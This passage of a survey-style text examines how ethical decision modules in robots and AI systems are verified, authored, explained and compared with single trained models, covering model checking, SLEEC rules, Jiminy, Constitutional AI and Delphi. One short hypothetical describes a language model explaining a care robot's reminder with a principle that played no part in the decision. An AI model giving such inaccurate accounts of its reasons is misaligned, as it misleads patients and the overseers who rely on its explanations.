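Suppose a programmer has written "if the patient refused, accept; otherwise, if harm is close, remind". The property to check is that the robot never accepts a refusal when it believes harm is close.

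| Refused | Harm is close | What the module does | Property holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing | Yes |
| No | Yes | Reminds | Yes |
| Yes | No | Accepts | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Accepts | No |

The last row is a counterexample, and the programmer can fix the mistake by checking for harm first. A week of trials on the ward might well have missed it if no patient refused an urgent dose.

### The proof about the consequence engine

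In 2015, Dennis and colleagues used model checking on their rebuilt consequence engine, the component that simulates each option before the robot acts. They wanted a result that didn't depend on any particular environment, so they replaced the simulation with a stand-in. For each of four abstract actions, it could return any combination of four outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls in, the human is in a collision, or the robot is. That makes $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ combinations. The model checker explored them all and proved

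$$\Box\Big(\big(B\,\text{sel}(a_1) \wedge B\,\text{out}(a_1, h)\big) \rightarrow \big(B\,\text{out}(a_2, h) \wedge B\,\text{out}(a_3, h) \wedge B\,\text{out}(a_4, h)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\Box$ means "always", $B$ means the engine believes what follows, $\text{sel}(a_1)$ means it has selected action $a_1$, and $\text{out}(a_1, h)$ means the human ends up in the hole if the robot performs $a_1$. In words, the engine selects an action it believes will leave the human in the hole only if it believes every other action would too.

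The researchers proved similar properties for the other outcomes. If the engine selects an action that drops the robot into the hole, then every alternative puts the robot or the human in the hole or involves the human in a collision. The robot would therefore fall into a hole to keep the human out of a collision. This follows from the priorities its designers chose, so the verification succeeded. Whether those priorities are good is a matter for validation. Dennis and colleagues list as a limitation that their language can't express an exception for an outcome that is very bad for the robot.

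The theorem also depends on the table of severities. The engine adds up the severity of everything that happens to the human. If a fall counts as 10 and a collision as 4, as in the original design, the fall is always worse. But suppose somebody later adds two more minor harms, each with a severity of 4. An action that causes all three minor harms then scores 12, so the engine chooses the fall. The theorem is now false, even though the engine hasn't changed. Keeping the table separate makes it easy to edit, but every edit requires running the check again.

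### Ethan's choice of plans

Dennis and colleagues had already verified an early version of Ethan, the agent for unmanned aircraft that ranks plans by their most serious violation. In the scenario they checked, another aircraft approaches head-on, and Ethan has tried turning right, as the rules of the air require. It has three plans left. Turning left breaks a rule of the air. Returning to base risks hitting an aircraft. An emergency landing risks hitting an aircraft or objects on the ground, and breaks a rule about height.

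The model checker let the intruder appear or vanish at any moment, so each plan could succeed or fail. The researchers proved four properties, one for each ethical concern. Together they establish that if Ethan chooses a plan that violates a concern, every plan it hasn't yet tried violates one at least as serious. Each proof took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

These four properties do not guarantee that Ethan always picks the most ethical plan. When turning left fails, Ethan returns to base. All four properties would still have held if it had chosen the emergency landing, which has two additional violations, because both plans violate the most serious concern. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind can establish that Ethan always picks the most ethical plan.

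Dennis's slides list three ways of exploring the aircraft's choices.

| What the checker varied | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|
| Which concerns each of several unnamed plans violates | The aircraft always selects the least unethical plan |
| Which plans from a fixed set are available | It lands on a road only if no field is available |
| Whether each plan succeeds | It always selects the least unethical plan |

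The check about roads and fields is the closest of these to validation. Someone decided beforehand that landing in an empty field is better than landing on a road, then checked that the ranking of concerns gave that result. This kind of check can expose a bad ranking, but only in scenarios someone has thought of.

### Asimov's laws on a walking robot

Bremner and colleagues verified the decision module of a working robot, the Nao that intercepts a "human" on the way to danger. In the 2015 study, researchers had rewritten the engine by hand for the model checker, but here a program translated the module's Python code. The team had also dropped the earlier robot's single numerical score for each action, partly because arbitrary numbers can give a model checker infinitely many cases to check.

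The properties express Asimov's three laws. Let $t_1 \prec_h t_2$ mean that task $t_1$ is better than $t_2$ for the human's safety, and let $\prec_o$ and $\prec_r$ make the same comparison for obeying orders and for the robot's safety. If the robot selects $t_1$ over $t_2$, then:

- $t_2 \prec_h t_1$ is false;
- if $t_2 \prec_o t_1$, then $t_1 \prec_h t_2$;
- if $t_2 \prec_r t_1$, then $t_1 \prec_h t_2$ or $t_1 \prec_o t_2$.

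The robot may disobey an order only to keep the human safer, and may endanger itself only for the human's safety or to obey an order.

These formulas follow the paper's verbal descriptions, which the printed versions of the first and third don't match. The printed first formula reverses the two tasks and would fail whenever the robot chose a safer task, so the researchers presumably ran a correct version. The printed third formula swaps the human's danger with the robot's. A model checker would still report success, because a robot that obeys the first law never meets the formula's condition. Somebody therefore has to check the properties as well as the program.

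| Case | States | Time for each property |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three tasks, any comparisons | Unknown | Stopped after a week |
| Three tasks, consistent comparisons only | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

In the run that Bremner and colleagues stopped, the stand-in for the rest of the robot could report that task 1 was better than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1. They then ruled out such inconsistencies, which reduced the number of cases enough for the checker to finish. In their supplementary material, they argue informally that real distances and times can't be inconsistent in this way. They also assume that no two tasks ever have the same distance or time. If the two best tasks tied on everything, neither would be better than the other, and the module would select nothing.

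In Bremner and colleagues' rescue experiments, the module chose among five tasks, two from the ordinary controller and three from the planner. They consider three tasks sufficient for verification because the planner adds three. A short argument by hand covers any number of tasks. The module selects a task only if it beats every other task, and all three properties hold whichever comparison makes it win. The three days of computing add evidence that the program matches the rule on paper, but this evidence concerns the translated program. For full assurance, Bremner and colleagues recommend developing a model checker that works directly on Python.

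### When the facts are wrong

All of these proofs start from the decision module's beliefs. Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can show a robot always does the right thing in an unpredictable world, but they write that "we can show its actions are taken for the right reasons". If the robot's tracking system fails to detect a person, the verified module will carry on with its task.

Suppose a decision depends on three independent facts, each of which is correct with probability 0.95. The probability that all three are correct is

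$$0.95^3 \approx 0.86.$$

If a decision depends on three facts, each correct 95% of the time and with independent errors, about 14 decisions in 100 rest on at least one false fact, even if the decision module is perfect. With ten such facts, all of them are correct only about 60% of the time. For three facts to all be correct 95% of the time, each would have to be correct about 98.3% of the time.

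The true figure could be a little better or worse. All three facts are correct 95% of the time if the errors always coincide, for example because one faulty camera causes them all, and 85% of the time if they never coincide. A false fact doesn't always change the decision. But 95% is an average, so a detector that recognises refusals 95% of the time across the whole ward may do much worse with patients who have difficulty speaking.

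More proofs about the decision module can't improve any of these numbers. Separation still has a modest benefit, because the hospital can test each detector on its own and find out which one most needs replacing.

### Correct parts that fail together

Engineers can combine proofs about separate modules through assume–guarantee reasoning. They prove that one module guarantees something about its output as long as certain assumptions hold, and that the next module works properly as long as it receives what the first one guarantees. Let $M_1$ be fact generation, $M_2$ decision making, $A$ the assumptions about the world, $G$ the guarantee that the facts are true, and $P$ the property that the hospital wants. Then

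$$\frac{\langle A \rangle\, M_1\, \langle G \rangle \qquad \langle G \rangle\, M_2\, \langle P \rangle}{\langle A \rangle\, M_1 \parallel M_2\, \langle P \rangle}.$$

The line means that the statement below it follows from the two above. If both proofs are correct, the combined system has property $P$ whenever the assumptions $A$ hold.

This works only if $G$ means the same thing in both proofs. The reversed ranks in Ethan's published program show how easily its meaning could differ. If one team labels the worst violation 1 and another team's module treats 1 as the mildest, both modules can meet their own specifications and together they will still choose the worst plan.

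A difference in timing is harder to spot. The care robot's fact generator might guarantee that the pill was in the dispenser when it last checked the weight, while the decision module assumes that the pill is there now. If the patient has taken the pill since that check, the robot gives a needless reminder. Both modules use the statement "the dose was not taken", so checking the format doesn't reveal the mismatch. The interface specification has to include the time each statement refers to and the units and direction of every scale, and both teams have to prove their results against it.

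Checking the assumptions while the robot is working also helps. Bremner and colleagues describe a method in which engineers write the assumptions down once, and software turns them into both the stand-in environment for the model checker and a monitor for the real robot. If the monitor detects that an assumption is false, the proof no longer covers the robot's situation, and the robot can react, perhaps by calling a person.

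Some failures don't involve any misunderstanding between modules. In their 2015 work, Dennis and colleagues also put the consequence engine into the five-by-five grid with two humans. The engine removes the less ethical actions, and an ordinary controller picks whichever remaining action brings the robot closest to its goal. They proved that the robot always reaches its goal, and that a human doesn't fall in if the robot believes that this human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them.

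However, PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, calculated that the second human falls into the hole about 72% of the time. Both this result and the theorem about safe paths are correct. Before anyone has moved, the robot can't tell that the humans are in danger, so the engine permits every safe move and the controller sends the robot to the far corner. The hole is then between the robot and the second human, so there is no safe path and the theorem doesn't apply. Neither component was responsible for keeping the robot within reach of the humans, and the engine looks only one action ahead.

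### What checking costs

The number of cases can grow very quickly. In Bremner and colleagues' module, comparing two tasks under one law has three possible results: the first is better, the second is better, or neither is. With three laws, one pair of tasks has $3^3 = 27$ combinations of results. Three tasks make three pairs and $27^3 = 19{,}683$ combinations. The five tasks in the rescue experiments make ten pairs and more than 200 trillion combinations, before counting the tie-breakers or ruling out inconsistent comparisons.

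*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extends ethical principles from single actions to whole plans, because judging each step separately can give the wrong answer. A utilitarian who judged each step separately would have to reject any step that makes things temporarily worse, even if it were necessary for a much better result later.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Difficulty of checking |
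|---|---|---|
| Deontological | No action in it is bad in itself | One pass through the plan |
| Do no harm | Every harm at the end would remain whichever actions the agent left out | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian | No reachable state is better than the final one | PSPACE-complete |

The do-no-harm principle is difficult to check because harms can have several sufficient causes. Suppose the care robot tells both the nurse and the patient's daughter about the refusal, and either message alone would violate the patient's privacy. Leaving out only one message doesn't prevent the harm, so a checker that tested one action at a time would clear both. The checker has to consider leaving out every combination of actions, and a plan with 20 actions has about a million combinations. The problem is co-NP-complete, which means that a counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but no method can settle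 every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Checking a plan against the utilitarian principle requires finding out whether any other plan leads to a better state. This is as hard as planning itself, which is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as co-NP-complete ones and probably harder.

These results concern the worst case. A plan with three actions has only eight combinations, which the care robot could easily check. But the difficulty comes from the ethical principle, so dividing a machine into modules can't remove it. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* finds similar problems in consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. The deontological principle in the table takes by far the least computing time to check because somebody has already decided which actions are bad in themselves, but saving computing time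 is a poor reason for an engineer to choose an ethical theory.

### How much evaluation researchers do

Top-down systems are usually the easiest to verify, since their rules are explicit and engineers have long experience of checking symbolic programs. It is plausible that separate parts are easier to verify, but many researchers haven't used this advantage. Zhong and colleagues' survey found that nearly half of the top-down papers it covered had no evaluation.

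In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith (2025) built a prototype that represents an autonomous system by its obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions and then applies model checking. Their experiments measured whether the computation was feasible, but did not test whether the system had the right obligations.

Validation is harder because somebody has to supply the right answers. Bremner and colleagues use Asimov's laws only as a well-known illustration and say that they aren't a viable code of ethics for machines. Some of the most detailed proofs in the field therefore concern rules that the researchers wouldn't recommend.

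Dennis and Fisher suggest that machines which learn their users' values could repeatedly test themselves on standard scenarios and report any preference that conflicts with ordinary ethics. These checks would be automatic and fast, but people would first have to write the scenarios and agree on the answers. Dennis's 2021 slides still list benchmarking as an open question.

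## Who can read, question and change the ethics

A formal proof may satisfy a regulator, but Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018) argue in *Building Jiminy Cricket* that it doesn't explain a machine's decision to ordinary people. Supporters of separation hope that people can work with the ethical rules directly. An ethicist would want to read and write the rules, and a patient would want to know why a robot did something and how to object. A researcher would want to build on somebody else's module.

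### Ethicists and other experts who do not program

Several researchers have tried to let non-programmers write formal rules in SLEEC DSL, a language for expressing social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. A set of rules first defines events, such as a fall, and measures, which are values the machine can supply at any time. The rules then use these names in the form "when … then … unless …". For example, when the user asks, the robot should open the curtains, unless the user is undressed.

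The definitions let a lawyer read the curtain rule without knowing anything about the robot's camera, but the lawyer does need to know whether "undressed" includes somebody in a nightgown. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) gives an example with two rules for a robot that detects a fall. One requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes, and the other forbids the call if the emergency level is below 2. Higher levels are presumably more serious. A nurse used to a triage scale on which 1 is the most urgent would think the second rule forbids calling for the patients who most need help.

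Some conflicts between rules are hard to find just by reading them. In an example from *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024), one rule gives a robot 40 minutes to open the curtains. Ten minutes later, another rule forbids opening them for the next 30 minutes. The ban ends exactly at the deadline, so the robot can't obey both rules, although each looks reasonable alone. Software can detect such conflicts, but its reports are often little more than lists of events and clock ticks.

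In *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), eight people wrote rules in this language. Two were engineers, and the others included a lawyer, an ethicist, a doctor and a psychologist. They wrote 233 rules, and the checking software found 40 problems, such as conflicts and redundant rules. This is good evidence that non-programmers can write formal rules, at least with researchers there to help. But the participants lost time to typing errors and undefined events, and often had to guess what was wrong.

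The researchers then improved the software and tried it on four people. All four resolved problems faster with the new version than with the old one, though each person worked on different cases with each version. The doctor was the fastest with both versions, ahead of the software engineer, so programming experience may not matter much for this task.

Kleijwegt and colleagues tested whether a language model could help two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology repair a set of four rules. The groups had 25 minutes per task. Without the model, each group repaired two rules before time ran out. With a model that explained the conflicts and suggested changes, both groups repaired all four, one group in half the time. The groups did the unaided task second, so practice can't explain the difference, although tiredness might.

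The study measured whether the conflicts disappeared, not whether the repaired rules still expressed what the experts wanted. Deleting either of the two rules about falls removes the conflict, but the repairs have opposite results for somebody with a minor injury. Experts who simply accept the model's suggestion therefore leave the ethical decision to the model.

There are few other studies of this kind. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports interviews with four academic experts about rules for a care robot. The experts generally found the rules correct and suggested small changes in wording. One also proposed using two complementary rules to better support the user's autonomy. However, the researchers chose the experts for their knowledge of ethical systems and SLEEC rules, so the interviews provide little evidence about nurses.

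A larger experiment on reading formal rules is less encouraging. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether formal specifications would guarantee that a team of robots won a game of capture the flag. Participants could answer that a specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed the team to lose. On average, they were right 45% of the time. Half the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%.

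The participants were too ready to approve specifications. When a specification allowed the team to lose, they were usually wrong about it, and they were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) warns that if somebody misunderstands a property they have written, the software will still check the property as written.

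These specifications contained between 17 and 49 symbols and had nothing to do with ethics, so the care robot's rules should be easier to read. But an ethics committee approving a set of rules has much the same task as the participants, since it must judge whether the rules exclude every bad outcome. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed people could interpret formal specifications, and found that none had tested this on anyone except the papers' own authors. A committee would probably do better looking at what the robot would do in particular cases, which is also how GenEth consults ethicists.

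### People affected by the machine

Some patients will want to know why the care robot reminded them about a pill they had already refused, though most will never want to read its rules. Liao and colleagues point out that EU data protection law gives people affected by automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

With separate modules, the robot can store the facts and rules behind each decision:

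- The patient refused the dose at 9:00.
- The patient has not taken it since.
- Harm begins at 13:00.
- The rule about harm outranks the rule about refusals.

The patient can then see what to object to. If they took the pill at 10:00, the second fact is wrong and a technician should check the dispenser. If they think nobody should ask twice, they disagree with the ranking of the rules, and the complaint should go to whoever approved that ranking.

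A patient can properly question a robot's decision only if the explanation matches what the decision module computed. Suppose the robot would have notified a nurse about a missed dose, but the line was busy, so it reminded the patient instead. A language model might then explain the reminder with a kind message about respecting the patient's independence. The patient would believe it, and might argue about a principle that had played no part in the decision. Even an accurate record would show that the robot believed the patient had missed the dose, but not why the scale and camera led it to that belief.

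Few early systems offered users much. Tolmeijer and colleagues counted these features in 48 systems for their 2020 survey.

| Feature | Share of systems |
|---|---|
| Explains its output | About 35% |
| Processes its input automatically | 27% |
| Has a user interface | About one in five |
| Lets users give feedback | Under 17% |

Almost all of the systems assumed that users couldn't influence the output. Many were prototypes, and the figures are now out of date. They also don't compare systems with and without separate modules, so they can't show whether separation helps. No later survey seems to have repeated the count. Zhong and colleagues' 2025 survey classifies evaluations by computing efficiency and ethical performance, but has no category for usability.

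### Other researchers

A researcher who wants to reuse a module needs its code and a description of its interface. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that papers usually specified the idea but rarely gave implementation details, let alone code. They also described a field of separate clusters whose members confirm one another's assumptions and communicate little with other clusters. Researchers in one cluster may therefore never see code published in another, even if they could use it.

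The work on SLEEC is a more hopeful example. Kleijwegt and colleagues use software that translates the rules into a notation for processes and runs a model checker on them. Kolyakov and colleagues translate the same language into a form of first-order logic, and their tool combines four previously published components. The code for both tools is public, and both teams tested them on rules for the same home-care robot. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) provides another logical translation, for solvers readily available on robot development platforms.

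These researchers mainly share the interface, not an ethical theory. Some of them have written papers together, so this is weaker evidence that strangers can build on one another's work.

### The Jiminy advisor

So far, the rules have come from one group whose members more or less agree. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre designed Jiminy, an adviser for cases where several stakeholders each have their own norms. The stakeholders share one vocabulary and one set of facts, but Jiminy stores each stakeholder's norms separately.

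Jiminy combines facts and norms into arguments. Some arguments defeat others, for instance because their conclusions conflict. An argument is acceptable if Jiminy rejects every argument that defeats it. Often more than one set of arguments is acceptable. If these sets support incompatible actions, there is a moral dilemma.

*The Jiminy Advisor*, in its longer version of 2023, uses the example of a smart speaker that overhears plans for something that could kill many people. The stakeholders' norms are:

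- **The law:** The manufacturer's device must comply with the law, and companies that do business in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation.
- **The user:** The speaker should protect its users' privacy, and it should report grave threats.
- **The manufacturer:** If there is a grave threat, the speaker should collect data without permission. A company registered in Norway counts as doing business there.

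Jiminy tries up to four steps and can stop as soon as no dilemma remains.

| Step | What Jiminy does | Recommendations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Considers each stakeholder separately | Obey the law; or collect data; or protect privacy |
| 2 | Considers all the arguments together | Collect data and report the threat; or protect privacy |
| 3 | Also combines norms from different stakeholders | Obey the law, report the threat and follow the GDPR; or collect data and report the threat; or follow the GDPR and protect privacy |
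| 4 | Ranks the stakeholders | Obey the law, report the threat and follow the GDPR |

The third step makes things worse here by increasing the possible recommendations from two to three. The manufacturer's norm about registration and the legal norm about doing business together produce a new argument for following the GDPR. If the law permitted the speaker not to protect privacy, instead of requiring it to follow the GDPR, the third step would help by settling the matter in favour of obeying the law and reporting the threat.

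In the original example, the ranking of the stakeholders resolves their disagreement. The law outranks the manufacturer if the device collects data. It outranks the user if there is a threat, but otherwise the user outranks the law. The arguments show what the stakeholders disagree about, but somebody still has to write the ranking, and *The Jiminy Advisor* assumes that it exists.

The result is also odd, because the speaker complies with a data protection law but does not protect privacy. This happens because the shared vocabulary lists "comply with the law" and "protect the privacy of users" as incompatible. A user who reads only the norms wouldn't see that incompatibility.

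Jiminy is well suited to explaining its recommendations. People usually want to know why a machine did one thing rather than another, and Jiminy can trace how the rejected argument was overridden. In this case, it could show the user that the argument for obeying the law overrode the argument for privacy, because the law has priority when there is a threat. This explanation comes from the same arguments that produced the recommendation. Jiminy's designers worked through examples but did not test the explanations on users. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) still says only that argumentation "may simplify" the task of explaining a decision.

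### Who gains authority when rules are easy to edit

When rules are easy to edit, programmers lose some control over a machine's ethics, but that control doesn't automatically pass to the people the machine affects. In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. Under the parents' norms, the home should alert them and not the police, while the legal norms require it to alert the police. This version of Jiminy ranks values instead of stakeholders, with legality at the top. The home calls the police under one formula for comparing sets of values, but both recommendations remain under another.

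Liao and colleagues expect certification authorities to supply such rankings, but suggest that users could choose their own in less critical systems. Their example is a smart home, which can't kill hundreds of people by failing, as an aircraft's autopilot can. But a child may consider a smart home critical if it can report them to the police, and the user who sets the ranking will probably be a parent.

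The order in which people enter their norms can also matter, because a user who has already seen the manufacturer's norms and the legal norms can tailor their own to win against them. Liao and colleagues recognise this as an unfair advantage.

The 2023 version has some protection against self-serving norms. Stakeholders can inspect one another's norms, and nobody can activate a ranking in their own favour just by insisting on their interpretation of the facts. But the example treats the existence of a threat as an undisputed fact. If the manufacturer supplies the threat detector, its engineers decide how sensitive the detector is, and therefore how often the law outranks the user. The designers acknowledge that stakeholders could debate what counts as a threat and say they left this out to keep the example short.

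They also mention giving users a switch that turns Jiminy off, so that it no longer constrains the machine's actions. The switch would protect users from a bad set of norms, but it would also let them remove protections put in by the law or other people.

Zhong and colleagues list five main open questions for the field, including who should decide what "ethical" means. Tolmeijer and colleagues identify three problems in using the public's values: deciding whose values count, finding out what they are, and combining them. On the care robot's ward, the hospital would have to decide whether relatives and former patients have a say, how to consult patients who can't speak, and what to do if nurses want fewer reminders than families do.

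Making the rules easier to edit solves none of these problems. If the hospital gives the password only to the head nurse, the head nurse gains most of the authority that the programmers lose. Being able to read the rule about refusals does little for a patient who can't get anyone to reconsider it.

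## A separate moral module or one trained model

The head nurse can have a password to the care robot's rules only because the robot stores them in one place. Most AI assistants now run on large language models, which don't store their rules in one place. The same trained network reads the nursing notes, judges the situation and writes the reply or command. This single-model approach is the main alternative to the three-part design and is far more widely used, so supporters of separation have to show that their extra parts achieve something a single model can't.

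### How written principles enter a trained model

Developers of language models do write down ethical principles. The practice goes back to *Constitutional AI*, a 2022 paper by researchers at Anthropic. They wanted to make an assistant harmless without asking people to label large numbers of harmful answers, so they wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, and had a language model apply it. Training had two stages:

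1. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a principle from the list, and rewrites it. The researchers then train the model on the rewritten answers.
2. For pairs of answers to the same request, a language model chooses the one that better fits a principle. The researchers use these choices to train a scoring model, and reinforcement learning then rewards the assistant for answers with high scores.

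People still judged which answers were helpful. After training, the assistant doesn't use the constitution directly. The principles have changed the same numerical weights that hold the network's knowledge of grammar and chemistry. In the notation used for the three modules, the source $s$ has shaped the policy $\pi$, but there is no separate set of rules $R$ to inspect.

Anthropic's constitution has since become longer and less like a list of rules. The version Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to build biological weapons. But it mostly explains what the company wants and why, and leaves the model to judge how to apply this. Claude models use the text to generate training examples and rank possible answers.

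OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it first published in May 2024 and has revised several times since. Users and companies that build products on the models can change the spec's defaults, such as those on style, but cannot override its fixed rules.

Anyone can read and criticise these texts, so they provide part of what supporters of separation want. But a nurse who has read either one still can't predict whether a robot built on such a model will remind the patient at 11:00. If the nurse objects to the reminder, there is no rule to edit, so the developer would have to change the text and retrain the model, which could also change its behaviour in situations unrelated to medication.

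The hospital can more quickly put its own rules in the instructions sent to the model with every request, which a nurse can change in a minute. However, the same network still interprets those rules and may weigh them against what it learned in training. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, 2025) uses a separate module to apply a user's personal constitution, and names it after the psychoanalytic idea of a conscience.

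Bombaerts (2026) objects to the idea of installing morality in a model at training time. One problem Bombaerts traces to this approach is that developers lack tools to monitor how a deployed system's moral properties drift. For instance, connecting a system to new tools could change its behaviour even though the wording of its constitution stayed the same.

### What a single model does better

Language models handle vague terms well. A model is trained on text that uses a word such as "professional" in a vast number of contexts, so it can usually apply the word to a new message without the intermediate rules that the customer service code lacked.

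The single model also handles the nurse's note better. The note says that the patient declined the morning tablet but will have it after breakfast. A language model can tell from this that the patient objects only to the timing, and can suggest bringing the tablet with breakfast, which wasn't among the robot's three options. To do the same, the three-part robot would need a term for the timing of a refusal, a rule that uses the term and a planner that proposes the new option. The single model needs none of these because no interface limits the information it can use in its judgement.

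A single model also removes the need to choose the relevant facts in advance, because it can reread the note whenever a new consideration comes up.

Rules also can't cover every situation, which is one reason Anthropic gives in its constitution for relying on the model's judgement. Jahn and colleagues, who argue for separation, accept that no set of rules could cover everything a therapy assistant will encounter, but they would rather have people correct the machine case by case than rely on its judgement.

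All of this shows that one model can often reach a sensible answer, but not that it will do so reliably or for reasons anyone can check.

### Delphi and its 1.7 million judgements

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined how much ethics a network can learn from examples alone. They trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, made mainly by educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Delphi takes a short description, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and answers with a verdict, in this case "it's bad".

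The researchers started from examples because they thought systems built on formal rules had proved brittle in real situations, and because they wanted to keep their own values out of the system as far as possible. They compared Delphi's verdicts with the crowdworkers' on examples that weren't in its training data.

| System | Verdicts that match the crowdworkers' |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 92.8% |
| GPT-3, with examples in its instructions | 82.8% |
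| GPT-4, without examples | 79.5% |
| GPT-3, without examples | 60.2% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that developers need to teach morality explicitly because general training isn't enough. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems. GPT-3 with some examples outperformed the much more capable GPT-4 without any, so part of Delphi's lead probably comes from learning how these crowdworkers assign labels. The comparison models are also several generations old.

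Delphi's handling of context is more impressive. It calls killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. In a test of 259 such situations, added context always moved its verdict in the same direction as people's, and by the right amount in 74.5% of cases. A programmer would need to write a great many default rules and exceptions to match this.

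The researchers tested Delphi for bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 social groups, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted any disagreement as an error. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, or about 105. It disagreed with about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class, and none of those about groups defined by gender or sexual orientation.

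When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the error rate fell to 0.2%. They take this as a sign that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as the state of the world. That may be correct, because someone could say that homeless people don't have a certain right and mean only that society denies it to them. But Delphi's answer doesn't show whether it treated the original sentence as a description or as a norm. A design with separate parts would have to classify the sentence as one or the other before applying any rule.

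The team collected about 200,000 further judgements, based on questions people had typed into Delphi's public demo. Training a new version on them reduced the error rates to 0.7% for the original wording and 0.1% for the wording with "should". In a rule module, "every group has every human right" would be a single line, and it would leave no errors in a test like this, provided the fact generator recognised the groups and the rights.

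### Rules that can be outvoted

Jiang and colleagues also built a hybrid that adds explicit rules to Delphi. The hybrid splits a description of an event into parts, generates paraphrases and gets Delphi's verdict on each. It then adds verdicts from symbolic rules based on ten principles by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". To apply these rules, it uses another trained model to infer what the event probably involves, then searches the result for morally important words.

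The verdicts often conflict, so the program has to drop some of them. Let $x_i$ be 1 if it keeps verdict $i$ and 0 if it drops it, and let $w_i$ be the weight of that verdict. For each conflicting pair there is another variable, $x_{ij}$, which can be 1 only if the program drops at least one of the two. The program chooses the values that

$$\text{maximise} \ \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{(i,j)} x_{ij}, \qquad x_{ij} \leq 2 - x_i - x_j,$$

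and takes a majority vote among the verdicts it has kept. Delphi's verdicts on the whole event and its paraphrases have a weight of 3. Its verdicts on the parts have a weight of 1, and so do the rules.

These weights matter a lot. Suppose Delphi labels an event acceptable in the original wording and in one paraphrase, while two rules forbid it. This makes four conflicting pairs.

| Verdicts kept | Weights | Conflicts resolved | Total |
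|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Only the rules | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Only Delphi's | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The program drops both rules. Such rules can outweigh Delphi's verdict if there are enough of them, or if Delphi contradicts itself across paraphrases, but "do not kill" is not a veto. The researchers chose the weights that worked best on their development data, so a moral principle's weight depends on how much it helps predict crowdworkers' verdicts.

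The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on morally charged questions that were difficult for Delphi, and 2% less accurate on ordinary ones. In one example, it rejects "mass genocide for greater good", which Delphi had labelled neutral. The hybrid is also more transparent, because users can see which verdicts conflicted and which ones the program dropped, but they still can't see how Delphi produced each verdict.

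### GRACE and the flattening problem

Jahn and colleagues think that adding rules or improving the training isn't enough, because the fault is in the way researchers usually define an AI agent. At each moment $t$, such an agent receives an observation $o_t$, updates its internal state $b$ and acts:

$$b_t = u(b_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(b_t).$$

The paper names four consequences of merging ethics and task into the policy $\pi$. People have no point at which they can challenge a decision, and they cannot find out the reasons for it. They must also verify the whole policy at once, and constraints that exist only implicitly in $\pi$ tend to fail in unfamiliar situations.

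The evidence on the last point is mixed. Delphi's bias against poor people supports it, but Delphi's performance on the bear and similar cases suggests that implicit constraints can extend quite well to new situations. Explicit rules can fail in unfamiliar situations too, as when the smart home didn't turn on its lights for an evacuation.

GRACE replaces the policy with three steps:

$$\Phi = \text{Moral}(o_t), \qquad a' = \text{Decide}(\Phi, o_t), \qquad a_t = \text{Guard}(a', \Phi, o_t).$$

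The Moral Module produces a set $\Phi$ of permitted types of action, and the Decision-Making Module, which contains the original AI agent, proposes an action $a'$. The observation appears in all three formulas, whereas in the strict three-part split the decision depends on the observation only through the facts. A language model inside GRACE can therefore still read a message closely, but it can also act on morally relevant details that the Moral Module never detected.

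#### Linking norms to outputs

A language model's most basic actions are things like producing the next piece of text or dialling a number. Ethical rules don't refer to such actions. There are reasons to protect someone's privacy, but no general reason to avoid a particular string of words. Jahn and colleagues therefore distinguish three levels:

- A primitive action is a single step, such as dialling a number.
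- A macro action is a whole sequence of steps together with the situations they lead to.
- A macro action type is a description that fits many such sequences, such as "report the risk of harm".

The Moral Module works with types and the Decision-Making Module with primitive actions. The types are the vocabulary they share.

Something still has to determine whether a step belongs to a permitted type. The paper acknowledges that this is difficult when the outcome is uncertain, but it is also difficult with ordinary text. Suppose the assistant has to protect a patient's location and writes to the patient's sister, "It might be a nice afternoon for a walk by the lake." The message doesn't name the patient or give an address, but the sister may well understand where the patient is. Only a system with a good grasp of language could recognise this as a disclosure, and that system would probably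 be another trained model.

#### Feedback from the moral advisor

GRACE gets its rules partly from a moral advisor, which may be a person, a committee or a written constitution. When the system does something wrong, the advisor names the action, the type of action it expected instead, and the reason. The Moral Module stores the reason as a default rule, much as Dargasz's agents do.

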